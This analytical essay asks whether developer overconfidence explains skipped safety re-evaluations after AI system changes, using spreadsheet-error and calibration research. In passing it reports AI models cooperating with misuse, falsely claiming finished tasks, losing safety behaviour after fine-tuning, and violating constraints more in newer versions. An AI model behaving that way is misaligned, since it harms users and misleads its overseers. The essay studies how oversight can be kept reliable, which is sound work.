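# Does developer overconfidence explain why AI safety evaluations are not repeated after a system changes?

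## The argument and the terms it uses

AI companies test their systems for danger before release, then keep changing them. They train the model further, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters, and any of these changes can make an earlier test result out of date. Repeating the tests takes time and money, which explains why some are skipped. Research on spreadsheets suggests another explanation. Raymond Panko, who studied spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, proposed that people rarely test their spreadsheets because they are too sure they are right. AI developers also build complicated things and must decide when to check them, so perhaps the same overconfidence leads them to skip safety tests after a change.

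### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "capabilities" for what a model can do and "propensities" for how it tends to behave. These need separate tests, since a model may be able to do something dangerous and still refuse to do it.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a capability test made up of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it on Claude Opus 5 before releasing the model in July 2026. Opus 5 scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a release.

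One example of a behaviour test is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which scores its models on conduct such as cooperating with misuse and misleading users. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily, but was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A newer model can improve on one behaviour and get worse on another, so a good result on one behaviour test is weak evidence about other behaviours.

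### What counts as a system change

A system change is any alteration to a deployed AI system that could alter its behaviour. The main kinds are these:

- Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) using new data.
- Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs faster or on cheaper hardware.
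- A new system prompt replaces the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- New tools let the model act where before it could only write, for instance by running code or browsing the web.
- Altered safeguards change the filters around the model that block certain requests or answers.

Only some of these changes alter the weights, but the others can still matter a good deal. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, with looser filters. A tester who asked both for help with the same dangerous experiment could therefore get different results from the same weights. Filters also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters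 in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and the filters continued to block work in virology and toxicology.

System prompts can serve a similar purpose. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt on its claude.ai website largely fixed the problem. A customer who uses the same model without that prompt does not get the fix.

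Changes to the weights are harder to inspect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, cites experiments in which fine-tuning weakened the tested models' safety behaviour. It also cites experiments in which training a model on insecure code led, under some conditions, to bad responses on subjects far from programming.

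The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that developers of today's models freeze the weights before testing, so an evaluation result holds until the next update. Models that kept learning from their users would drift away from the tested version without any update, but the essay puts that some way off for the most advanced systems. However, a system can change before the next update even if its weights stay frozen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

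Much of the public evidence is about the move from one model to its successor, which is a bigger step than most changes to a system already in use. It is still relevant because a customer whose product switches to the successor experiences the switch as a change.

### Full repeats, partial repeats and carried-over results

After a system changes, a developer can rerun every test that the earlier version went through (a full repeat) or only some of them (a partial repeat). A carried-over result is an old finding that the developer assumes still holds without running a new test. One release can include both new tests and carried-over results.

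Anthropic repeated only some of its biological risk evaluations for Opus 5. It ran the automated tests but left out expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves what people can do. Its reason was that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, an existing model. More generally, Anthropic says that it may omit such work on models like this because the work is "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". That is a forecast of what the tests would show, made without running them. It may well be a good forecast, but it is the kind of judgement that overconfidence would distort.

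Other partial repeats follow a fixed rule. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen set of tests, drawn from a product's core uses and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the main body of documents changes, and the developer compares the results with earlier ones to look for weakened refusals, new factual errors or leaks of private data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had earlier proposed repeating a "lightweight risk assessment" before large updates. Under a fixed rule, the person who made the change does not decide whether to test it, so their confidence matters less. Someone must still choose the tests, however, and a set built from past failures may miss new kinds of failure.

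Carried-over results are often less visible. When experts probed Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons, they generally used what Anthropic calls an "earlier (but representative)" snapshot, meaning a copy saved during training, with its harmlessness safeguards removed. Removing them made sense because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. But the findings apply to the released model only if the snapshot was representative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a similar inference, from earlier models to current ones. One of its arguments that the company's current models have no severe hidden misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that testing has missed) rests on experience with prior models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

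Some direct evidence shows how badly a carried-over result can mislead. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and compared how often each violated its constraints. The rate fell in five families and rose in four, so anyone who applied the older model's result to the newer one would have been too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large to attribute to sampling error, and in those two families the older result would have been far too optimistic.

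A repeated evaluation can give a different result even if the system has not changed. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The ranking flipped although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful, which seems right, but a small shift in score after a system change may therefore come from the test.

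### Under-testing

Under-testing means skipping a test whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a change has introduced a harmful fault, *d* the probability that the test would reveal the fault, *L* the loss that finding it in time would prevent, and *c* the cost of the test. Leaving false alarms aside, skipping the test is under-testing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

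A skipped test does not by itself show that a developer is overconfident, because skipping can be sensible when a test takes a lot of resources and would probably miss the fault. In one exercise that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, teams of PhD biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to work out a defence against an engineered crop disease. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes security benchmarks that are becoming too expensive to build because they need so much computing power, and testers who share a single rate-limited connection to the model and run out of time before release. The benefit of testing may also be smaller than it looks, because *d*, the chance that a test detects the fault, can be low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods give unreliable assessments of both capabilities and propensities.

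Whether a test is worth running also depends on whose loss *L* counts. In an invented example, a test costs $100,000, the chance of a fault is 2%, and the test would catch the fault half the time. If the fault would cost the developer $5 million, the test is worth $50,000 to the developer, which is less than its price, so the developer is better off skipping it. If the same fault would cost the public $200 million, the test is worth $2 million to society, and skipping it is under-testing by that standard. Overconfidence plays no part, since the developer had the right value for *p*.

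Now suppose the developer's own loss is $20 million. The test is then worth $200,000 to the developer, who should run it. A developer who puts the chance of a fault at 0.5% instead of 2% will value the test at $50,000 and skip it. Overconfidence can explain a skipped test only in a case like this, where the true risk would justify the test but the risk the developer believes in does not.

### The argument in four steps

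Applied to AI, Panko's idea becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who build complex things overrate the accuracy of their own work.
2. Such confidence reduces checking.
3. AI developers who have just changed a model are in a relevantly similar position.
4. So they will test too little after changes.

The first two steps generalise what Panko wrote about spreadsheets in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003). He conjectured that the rarity of testing "may be because" developers are overconfident. His experiments found plenty of overconfidence but could not measure whether people tested more once they were less sure. In a later paper, *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, he called overconfidence the traditional explanation and turned to others, chiefly "risk blindness", people's unawareness of their errors as they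 make them. Panko's argument is about spreadsheets, and the third step and the conclusion about AI extend it.

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates three meanings that psychologists give to "overconfidence." The first step of the argument concerns overestimation, which is rating one's own performance higher than it is. This step would be false if builders were well calibrated, meaning that their stated chances of error matched how often they erred. To check this for AI, one could take the updates that developers gave a 5% chance of having weakened a model's refusals and see whether about one in twenty had done so.

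Step two would be false if people who doubt their work tested it no more than people who trust it. It could also be false even if confident people did test less, because reluctance to test might cause the confidence. Panko himself raises this possibility, suggesting that people may persuade themselves their work is accurate because testing is tedious and they want to avoid it. If so, making people less confident might not lead them to test more.

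The third step looks the weakest. A spreadsheet's author can read the formulas they wrote, but someone who fine-tunes a model cannot read the result in that way, and may be more cautious if they realize this. Spreadsheet users also mostly decide for themselves whether to test, whereas an AI company may have a release policy that determines this regardless of what the engineer believes. Panko concedes that his account covers only individuals and that groups and corporations have to accept testing too. The step fails if changing a model does not make developers overconfident, or if their confidence has little effect on which tests they run.

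Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because developers can test less without testing too little. A developer who would otherwise have run many worthless tests could drop some of them and still run every test worth running, in which case the conclusion would be false. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to the premises, as in the example where a well-calibrated developer skips a test because other people would bear the loss.

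No published study appears to measure both how confident AI developers are after changing a model and whether they then test it again. The closest is *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), which surveyed people who build software on top of AI models. They tested more often for problems in the model's behaviour (an average frequency rating of 3.22) than for problems with data (2.95) or misuse (2.94). These ratings cover testing in general, and the study did not measure confidence after a change. It also found that developers often trust the reputation of the company that supplies the model, but this is confidence in somebody else's work, so it falls outside the first step of the argument. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked about confidence and checking together, but its respondents were scientists recalling one occasion when they had used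 AI-written code, and it recorded only the checks they remembered and chose to mention.

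## Spreadsheet builders: their errors, confidence and testing

Researchers have studied spreadsheet errors since the 1980s. They have audited companies' working files and given people small problems with known answers. A few have also asked the builders how sure they were of their work.

### How many spreadsheets contain errors

The share of working spreadsheets found to have errors depends on how hard auditors look and which errors they count. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) pools audits of 367 working spreadsheets, and the auditors found errors in only 24% of them. But three quarters of those spreadsheets come from a single 1992 audit, which reported only errors large enough to require extra tax payments. Auditors found errors in 91% of the 54 spreadsheets they examined from 1997 on. Panko's later review, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), covers 85 inspections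 that took several days per spreadsheet, and reports that 94% found errors. Some of these auditors also ignored small errors. The accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if a bottom-line value was off by at least 5%, and 21 of the 23 it audited were wrong by that standard.

Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) report milder results in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the person who built the file. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117 between them, but 47 of these changed no result, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same number as the right one. Most of the others were small, though four changed a figure by more than 100%, and the largest error exceeded $100 million.

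These 25 spreadsheets may be better than average, since volunteers chose them and the researchers had asked for files that their builders understood well. The same team had earlier audited 50 spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that this audit missed errors, since the inspectors spent a mean of only 3.25 hours on each file. It is probably too strong to say that nearly all spreadsheets are wrong, and many errors are harmless. Even in the milder study, though, anyone who assumed that each spreadsheet was free of errors would have been wrong about 16 of the 25.

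Spreadsheet builders do not seem to be unusually careless. Panko's review reports an average error rate of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies, while large collections of software inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Spreadsheets go wrong so often because one result may depend on many cells. Suppose that each cell has a chance *e* of being wrong, that errors occur independently, and that *N* cells feed into the result. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *e*, so all of them are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The chance of at least one error is therefore

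*E* = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

With an error rate of 2% per cell, a chain of 25 cells has a 40% chance of containing an error and a chain of 100 cells has an 87% chance.

The formula fits at least one experiment quite well. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a small spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall. His own solution had 25 cells. The students made errors in 1.7% of cells, from which the formula predicts that about 35% of the spreadsheets would be wrong, and 38% were.

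Panko then taught most of the students how to look for errors and gave them back their own spreadsheets. Of the 19 students who tried to correct a faulty spreadsheet, only three succeeded. In two other experiments, accountants and business students found about half of the errors in spreadsheets that the experimenters had built. Panko suspects that the thinking that leads people to make an error also keeps them from noticing it later.

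Such a low detection rate makes a self-check less valuable. If 38% of spreadsheets are faulty, a self-check that catches 16% of the faults (three in 19) will find a fault in about 6% of spreadsheets. An outside check that catches half the faults will find a fault in 19% of them. A builder who skips the self-check may not lose much, even if they badly misjudge their own accuracy.

### How many organisations test

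Commercial software developers spend 30% to 50% of their development resources on testing, according to Panko. Companies seem to do far less with spreadsheets. In 2005 Panko asked the audience of a webcast for finance professionals what share of its important financial spreadsheets their company tested. Of the 862 respondents, 44% answered "almost none" or "under 10%", while 16% answered "nearly all" (Panko and Ordway, 2008, *Sarbanes-Oxley*). The 16% may be too high, because most respondents used "testing" to mean looking the spreadsheet over, not checking it cell by cell.

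In *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011) surveyed 38 companies that were working to comply with a 2002 US law that makes executives of listed companies answerable for their controls over financial reporting. They asked whether each company had a documented procedure for testing the accuracy of changes to a spreadsheet, which is close to the question of repeat evaluations in AI. Of the 31 that answered, 61% did not. Nearly three quarters had no documented procedure for tracking changes, which must make it hard to know when a new test is due. 21 of 24 had no policy specific to spreadsheets.

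A company can test without a written procedure, and 58% of those that answered a longer questionnaire had a formal review process. But the spreadsheets were important and in a regulated area, and the respondents were mostly internal auditors or compliance staff, who should have known of any written procedure.

Scientists do not seem to be much stricter about testing. In a small survey by AlTarawneh and Thorne, described in Discover magazine, only 20% of researchers had colleagues check their spreadsheets for errors. Most tested them alone or not at all. In *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, Takaki (2005) had some builders think aloud as they worked and observed very little testing.

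None of this shows that confidence is the reason. When Powell and colleagues asked builders what kept them from making better spreadsheets, they most often blamed time pressure. Many were not especially surprised to hear of a possible error. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was good enough, and others said that nobody used the result any more. These builders did not think their spreadsheets were perfect, but they had decided, rightly or wrongly, that more accuracy was not worth the effort.

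Experienced users also know that spreadsheets are risky. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users*, selected 175 highly experienced people who built large spreadsheets and considered them critical to their jobs. Of these, 74% said spreadsheets posed a medium or high risk to their organisation, but only 30% thought the organisation was fully aware of the risk. However, people can think spreadsheets are dangerous in general and still believe their own are fine.

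Panko and Ordway describe a vicious circle in which a firm that does not test its spreadsheets never learns how many errors they contain, and so sees no need to test. Other feedback may do little to reveal the errors. If a company buys another firm based on a faulty spreadsheet and the deal goes badly, its managers can easily blame unforeseen events. On this account, overconfidence is partly a result of not testing, as well as a possible cause of it.

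### How sure builders are of their work

Brown and Gould (1987) gave nine experienced spreadsheet builders three word problems each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every builder made at least one error. On average, the builders still rated themselves "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate.

That looks like overconfidence, but the rating is hard to interpret. Panko points out that "quite confident" was only the fourth of five points on the scale, which may mean no more than moderate confidence. Panko also notes that the error rate falls from 63% to 44% if one excludes omissions, where the builder left out something the problem called for. Builders may be right to trust every formula they wrote and still not notice that one is missing.

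Panko asked people to estimate the chance that they had made an error, so that he could compare their answers with error rates. This estimate is called the expected error probability. In his first experiment, 80 management information systems students built a two-year projected income statement for a company that sells microwave slow cookers. All had taken a spreadsheet course and a later course that used spreadsheets extensively. Panko excluded accounting and finance students because they would have had specialist knowledge. He randomly assigned 35 of the 80 students to work alone and the other 45 to work in groups of three, and asked for their estimates when they had finished.

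| | Working alone | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimated chance of an error | 18% | 13% |
| Median estimated chance of an error | 10% | 5% |
| Spreadsheets that contained an error | 86% | 27% |

The students who worked alone were greatly overconfident. Every one of them estimated their own chance of error at below 86%. They also thought they had done slightly better than others working alone, whose chance of error they put at 22%. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they had been among the few to make no errors, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

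The evidence of overconfidence is weaker for the groups. Panko treated their 27% error rate as exact and found the difference from 13% highly significant. But 27% is only four groups out of 15, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, and the groups may have been overconfident or about right. They were certainly much better calibrated than the students working alone, because they made fewer errors. Confidence was about the same in both conditions while accuracy differed enormously, which fits the hard-easy effect (confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder).

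### What happened when Panko warned people

In his second experiment, Panko had 55 students build two spreadsheets, the wall bid and a harder version of the income statement, in random order. Before they started, 28 students read that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income statement and 40% on the wall bid. The other 27 got no warning. Everyone estimated their chance of error on each task before starting and again after finishing.

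| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean expected error probability before the tasks | 37% | 56% |
| Mean expected error probability after the tasks | 31% | 43% |
| Income statements with errors | 85% | 68% |
| Wall bids with errors | 52% | 46% |
| Students who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning made the students less confident at the start. It raised their estimates by about the same amount on both tasks, 20 points for the income statement and 19 for the wall bid, even though the income statement warning was twice as bad. The students may have taken it more as a general reason to worry than as information about each task.

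By the end, the difference in confidence between warned and unwarned students was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). It was still large for the income statement, where warned students put their chance of error at 52% and the others at 30%, but had almost disappeared for the wall bid, at 34% and 31%. Both groups had become more confident as they worked. Panko's explanation is that people catch some of their errors and conclude that they are good at catching errors. Part of the rise in confidence could be reasonable, since fixing errors leaves fewer of them, but it moved the students' estimates further from their actual error rates.

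The share of students who got both spreadsheets right was 7% (two of 27) without the warning and 25% (seven of 28) with it, which Panko considered perhaps the most important result. His text gives the significance level as 0.40, which would mean hardly any evidence of an effect, but this appears to be a misprint for 0.040, the figure in his results table. His test statistic (*z* = 1.78) agrees with the table if the test is one-sided, meaning that it checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Neither task shows a significant improvement by itself. The warning may well have helped, but the evidence is weak.

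The warning probably improved calibration more than Panko suggests. He remarks that none of the students' estimates came near the two groups' failure rates, 93% and 75%. But those are the rates of getting at least one of two spreadsheets wrong, and the students had estimated their chance of error on each spreadsheet separately. Per spreadsheet, the unwarned students expected errors 31% of the time and made them about 69% of the time. The warned students expected errors 43% of the time and made them 57% of the time. On this comparison, the warning cut the gap from about 38 points to 14, roughly half through greater doubt and half through fewer errors.

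Panko suggested next giving people a series of spreadsheet tasks, with detailed feedback on their errors after each. Justin Goo's doctoral dissertation at the University of Hawaii (2002) studied the effect of feedback on confidence. According to Panko, overconfidence fell somewhat but errors did not fall by a statistically significant amount. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether feedback failed to improve accuracy or the study was too small to detect an improvement. Either way, Goo's result makes it riskier to rely on the rise from 7% to 25%. Panko later called the fall in errors in his own experiment "minimal".

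Neither of Panko's experiments measured whether less confident people test more. The warned students may have checked more as they worked, or they may have built more carefully. Their work might also have improved for a reason other than lower confidence, for instance because they inferred from the warning that the experimenter cared about errors.

### How people judge a long chain of steps

Panko also asked the students in the second experiment how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. Their average answer was 12.5%, with almost no difference between the warned and unwarned groups. His solution to the income statement had 42 cells, so the compounding formula gives

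*E* = 1 − (1 − 0.125)^42 = 99.6%.

(The paper prints the formula with a plus sign inside the brackets, which would make the probability negative, but its results use the correct version.) For the 25 cells of the wall bid, the formula gives a 96.5% chance of at least one error. Anyone who believed the 12.5% should therefore have been almost certain of making an error somewhere. Before starting the income statement, however, the unwarned students put their chance of making an error at only 40%.

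The formula can also be used to work out the error rate per cell from the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet. A 40% chance of error over 42 cells implies an error rate of about 1.2% per cell, roughly a tenth of what the students had said. Their actual failure rate of 85% implies about 4.4%. So the students were too pessimistic about single cells and too optimistic about the whole spreadsheet. They seem to have judged the spreadsheet as a whole without working out how small chances of error add up across cells, and Panko suggests that this may underlie overconfidence.

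If he is right, telling people that they make mistakes may not help much, because they already know. They would need to know how often whole spreadsheets fail, which Panko told them in his warning.

A spreadsheet's appearance may also affect how much people trust it. Reithel, Nichols and Robinson (1996), whose study Panko describes, showed people spreadsheets that were long or short and well or poorly formatted. People were much more confident in the long, well-formatted one than in the other three, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. Panko suggests that when a spreadsheet is neatly laid out but too large to check easily, people stop thinking about whether it is right.

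Experts can also misjudge chains, but by overestimating the chance of an error. In *Hitting the Wall*, just after giving the correct formula, Panko says that an error rate of 1% over only ten or twenty cells brings the chance of an error "very close to 100%". The formula gives about 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty.

### Whether students can stand in for professionals

Panko's participants were undergraduates with little or no experience of building spreadsheets at work. He defends this choice by citing a study he ran with Ralph Sprague, in which they gave the wall task to undergraduates and two groups of MBA students. The error rate was 35% among both the undergraduates and the MBA students with little experience, and 24% among the MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. Panko reports no significant differences, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the study could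 easily have missed a real difference. The experienced group made errors in 1.1% of cells, about half the rate of the other groups.

If experience does halve the error rate per cell, it would have reduced the share of faulty spreadsheets among students working alone in the first experiment from 86% to about 63%. Professionals who put their chance of error at 18%, as the students did, would still have been badly overconfident. But it is unclear whether professionals would have been that confident. The comparison with MBA students covers only errors, and the best evidence on experienced builders' confidence is the five-point ratings from Brown and Gould's nine participants.

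The students also had little at stake, since they took part for extra credit and no business decision depended on their answers. A professional whose job depends on a figure might think harder about the chance that it is wrong, or might be more reluctant to admit it. Both experiments also had people build new spreadsheets from a written problem, whereas people at work often inherit a spreadsheet or alter one that has been in use for years. Someone who changes a few formulas in a file that has always seemed to work could be more or less confident than Panko's students.

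## What overconfidence is and when people show it

Panko's students greatly overrated their own spreadsheets, but people are not overconfident about everything. They often underestimate how well they do on easy tasks, and when weather forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Whether AI developers are more like the students or the forecasters depends on what they have to judge and how much they learn afterwards about whether they were right.

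### How to score confidence

One forecast cannot show whether somebody is well calibrated. An engineer who is 90% sure that an update left a model's refusals intact, and turns out to be wrong, may just have been unlucky. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) therefore defines calibration over many judgements.

The simplest measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers, so a positive score means overconfidence. BIT, a British company that applies behavioural science to public policy, scored 65 of its own employees this way. They got 68.5% of the questions right with an average confidence of 63.7%, so they were underconfident by 4.8 percentage points.

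Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this score. For example, a developer might make 200 updates and state the probability that each one left the model's refusals intact.

| Stated probability | Number of updates | Share with refusals intact | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 80% | −10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 85% | +5 points |
| 100% | 50 | 90% | +10 points |
| All (mean 87.5%) | 200 | 85% | +2.5 points |

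Overall, the developer is only 2.5 points overconfident. But they were certain about 50 updates and wrong about five of those, and these are the updates they would be least likely to test again. The calibration index shows this better. It squares the gap in each row and averages the squares, giving more weight to rows with more updates:

*C* = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*(*r* − *c*)²

*r* is the stated probability in a row, *c* is the proportion that turned out right, *n* is the number of updates in the row and *N* is the total number of updates. The example gives (50 × 0.10² + 100 × 0.05² + 50 × 0.10²) / 200 = 0.00625. A perfectly calibrated person would score 0. The square root of 0.00625 is about 0.08, so the developer's stated probabilities were typically off by about 8 percentage points.

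Squaring removes the sign, so the index does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 500 general-knowledge questions to untrained volunteers and to a group of mostly psychologists who studied overconfidence. The two groups had similar indexes (0.0118 and 0.0100), but the volunteers were overconfident by 5.7 points and the second group was underconfident by 6.8 points.

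A developer can also score well on the index without making useful forecasts. If 85% of updates leave refusals intact, a developer who says "85%" every time will score a perfect 0 without helping anyone decide which updates to test. Measuring calibration this way also takes a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 80% when the right figure is 70%, and 20% when it is 35%. On a test of 100 questions, this person had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. An AI company would probably need records of several hundred updates to learn much about its engineers' calibration.

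### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Overestimation is one kind of overconfidence. Another is overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks they came top but half the class did better. A third is overprecision, which is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, for instance by giving too narrow a range for the length of the Nile.

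Moore and Healy measured all three in the same people. They gave 82 participants 18 quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 10 | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Mean estimate of own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
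| Overestimation | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Overplacement | +0.48 | +0.04 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but still thought they had done worse than others. On the easy ones, they did the opposite. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, and more so when judging others.

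Suppose that someone expected a score of *m* and comes out of the quiz with the impression that they scored *y*. Their best estimate of their score is

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*, where *w* = *v*<sub>E</sub> / (*v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>).

The three variances describe the error in the impression (*v*<sub>E</sub>), how much quizzes differ in difficulty (*v*<sub>S</sub>) and how much people differ in skill or luck (*v*<sub>L</sub>). The less reliable the impression, the more weight goes to the expectation. (The paper prints *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub> above the line, but that is the weight for estimating the average score on the quiz.)

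For example, someone expects to score 5 points but scores 1. If they give the expectation a weight *w* of 0.2, they will on average estimate their score at 1.8. They know less about others, so they might give the expectation a weight of 0.5 and guess that others scored 3. They have overrated themselves by 0.8 points but still believe they scored 1.2 points less than others.

On this account, people can overestimate their work without being vain. A reasonable person with an unreliable impression of their work will overestimate it whenever the task is harder than they expected. Panko's students do not quite fit this account, because most of those who worked alone failed yet rated themselves slightly above others. Perhaps their errors were so hard to notice that the task felt easy.

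Overprecision did not depend on difficulty in this way. Participants were on average 90.5% sure that the score in question fell within ranges Moore and Healy had worked out, but only 73.1% of the ranges contained it. Confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain why.

A developer who is 98% sure that an update left safety unchanged, when only 90% of such updates do, shows both overestimation and overprecision. Moore and Healy point out that a yes-or-no judgement cannot separate the two, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overrating one's chance of being right. Asking for a range makes it possible to tell them apart. For example, a developer might be 90% sure that the share of harmful requests the model refuses will change by less than one point. If the actual change falls outside such ranges much more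 than 10% of the time, the developer is overprecise, even if they are not too optimistic on average. Overplacement would be an unwarranted belief that one's own updates cause fewer problems than other developers' do. It matters less here because that comparison does not settle whether a particular update needs a test.

### The hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people whether drawings were by European or Asian children, and whether stocks would rise or fall. People got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks right, about what they would have got by guessing. Their mean confidence was 68% for the drawings and 65% for the stocks, according to Plous's textbook chapter *Overconfidence*.

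Across 16 such experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so people noticed when questions were harder but did not lower their confidence enough. In this kind of test, overconfidence disappears when people get about 80% of the questions right, and on easier questions they tend to be underconfident.

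This complicates the argument about AI developers. If 95% of updates leave safety unchanged, it is easy to predict no change, and developers might well be less sure of that prediction than they should be. Moore and Healy cite evidence that people overestimate unlikely risks, such as being injured in a terrorist attack. The first step of the argument, that builders overrate their own work, is therefore most plausible for kinds of change that often reduce safety.

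### Misleading questions and random error

Some psychologists think that experimenters have created much of the overconfidence they report. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed this to the choice of questions. Someone who is asked which of two German cities is larger, and does not remember, looks for a clue, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 people in which only one city had such a team, and found that the city with the team was larger in 91% of them.

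Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% sure. That confidence is justified if the experimenter draws pairs of cities at random. But if the experimenter favors pairs with surprising answers, the clue is wrong more often, and the person looks overconfident despite having judged the clue correctly. According to the theory, overconfidence and the hard-easy effect should disappear when the questions are representative, and two experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues supported its predictions.

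They also expected people to answer differently when asked how many of the last 50 questions they got right. People can answer that by recalling how they did on similar tests, which they cannot do for a single question about cities. So an engineer who is too sure that today's update is harmless might still give a fair estimate of how many of their last 50 updates caused trouble.

Whether greater confidence goes with greater accuracy depends on the questions. Koriat (2018) analysed 16 experiments with two-option questions and found that more confident answers were more often right on questions that most people got right, but more often wrong on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that people have no general ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and that confidence works as a guide because the clues people rely on are usually sound.

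But fairer questions do not seem to remove overconfidence completely. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, concluded from the debate that some remains. Plous describes experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people predicted their own and others' behaviour. Across more than 10,000 judgements, they were overconfident by roughly 10% to 15%, although the subject was familiar.

If Gigerenzer and colleagues are right, an engineer with long experience of similar updates should be fairly well calibrated, because nobody chooses those updates to trick them. The engineer would be less well calibrated on a new kind of update if the signs that used to mean an update was safe no longer did. Koriat's result suggests that when most engineers fail to foresee a change's harm, the most confident engineers would be wrong most often.

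A second criticism is that random error can make sound judgements look miscalibrated. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed this out in 1994, and Moore and Healy build on their work. Suppose a developer's updates are of two equally common types, one safe 70% of the time and the other 90%, and the developer knows these rates. But in one case out of four, they mistake one type for the other and state the wrong figure. Only 85% of the updates they call "90%" are then safe, because some are of the 70% type. For the same reason, 75% of the updates they call "70%" are safe. The developer looks overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, although their mean confidence matches their accuracy (both are 80%).

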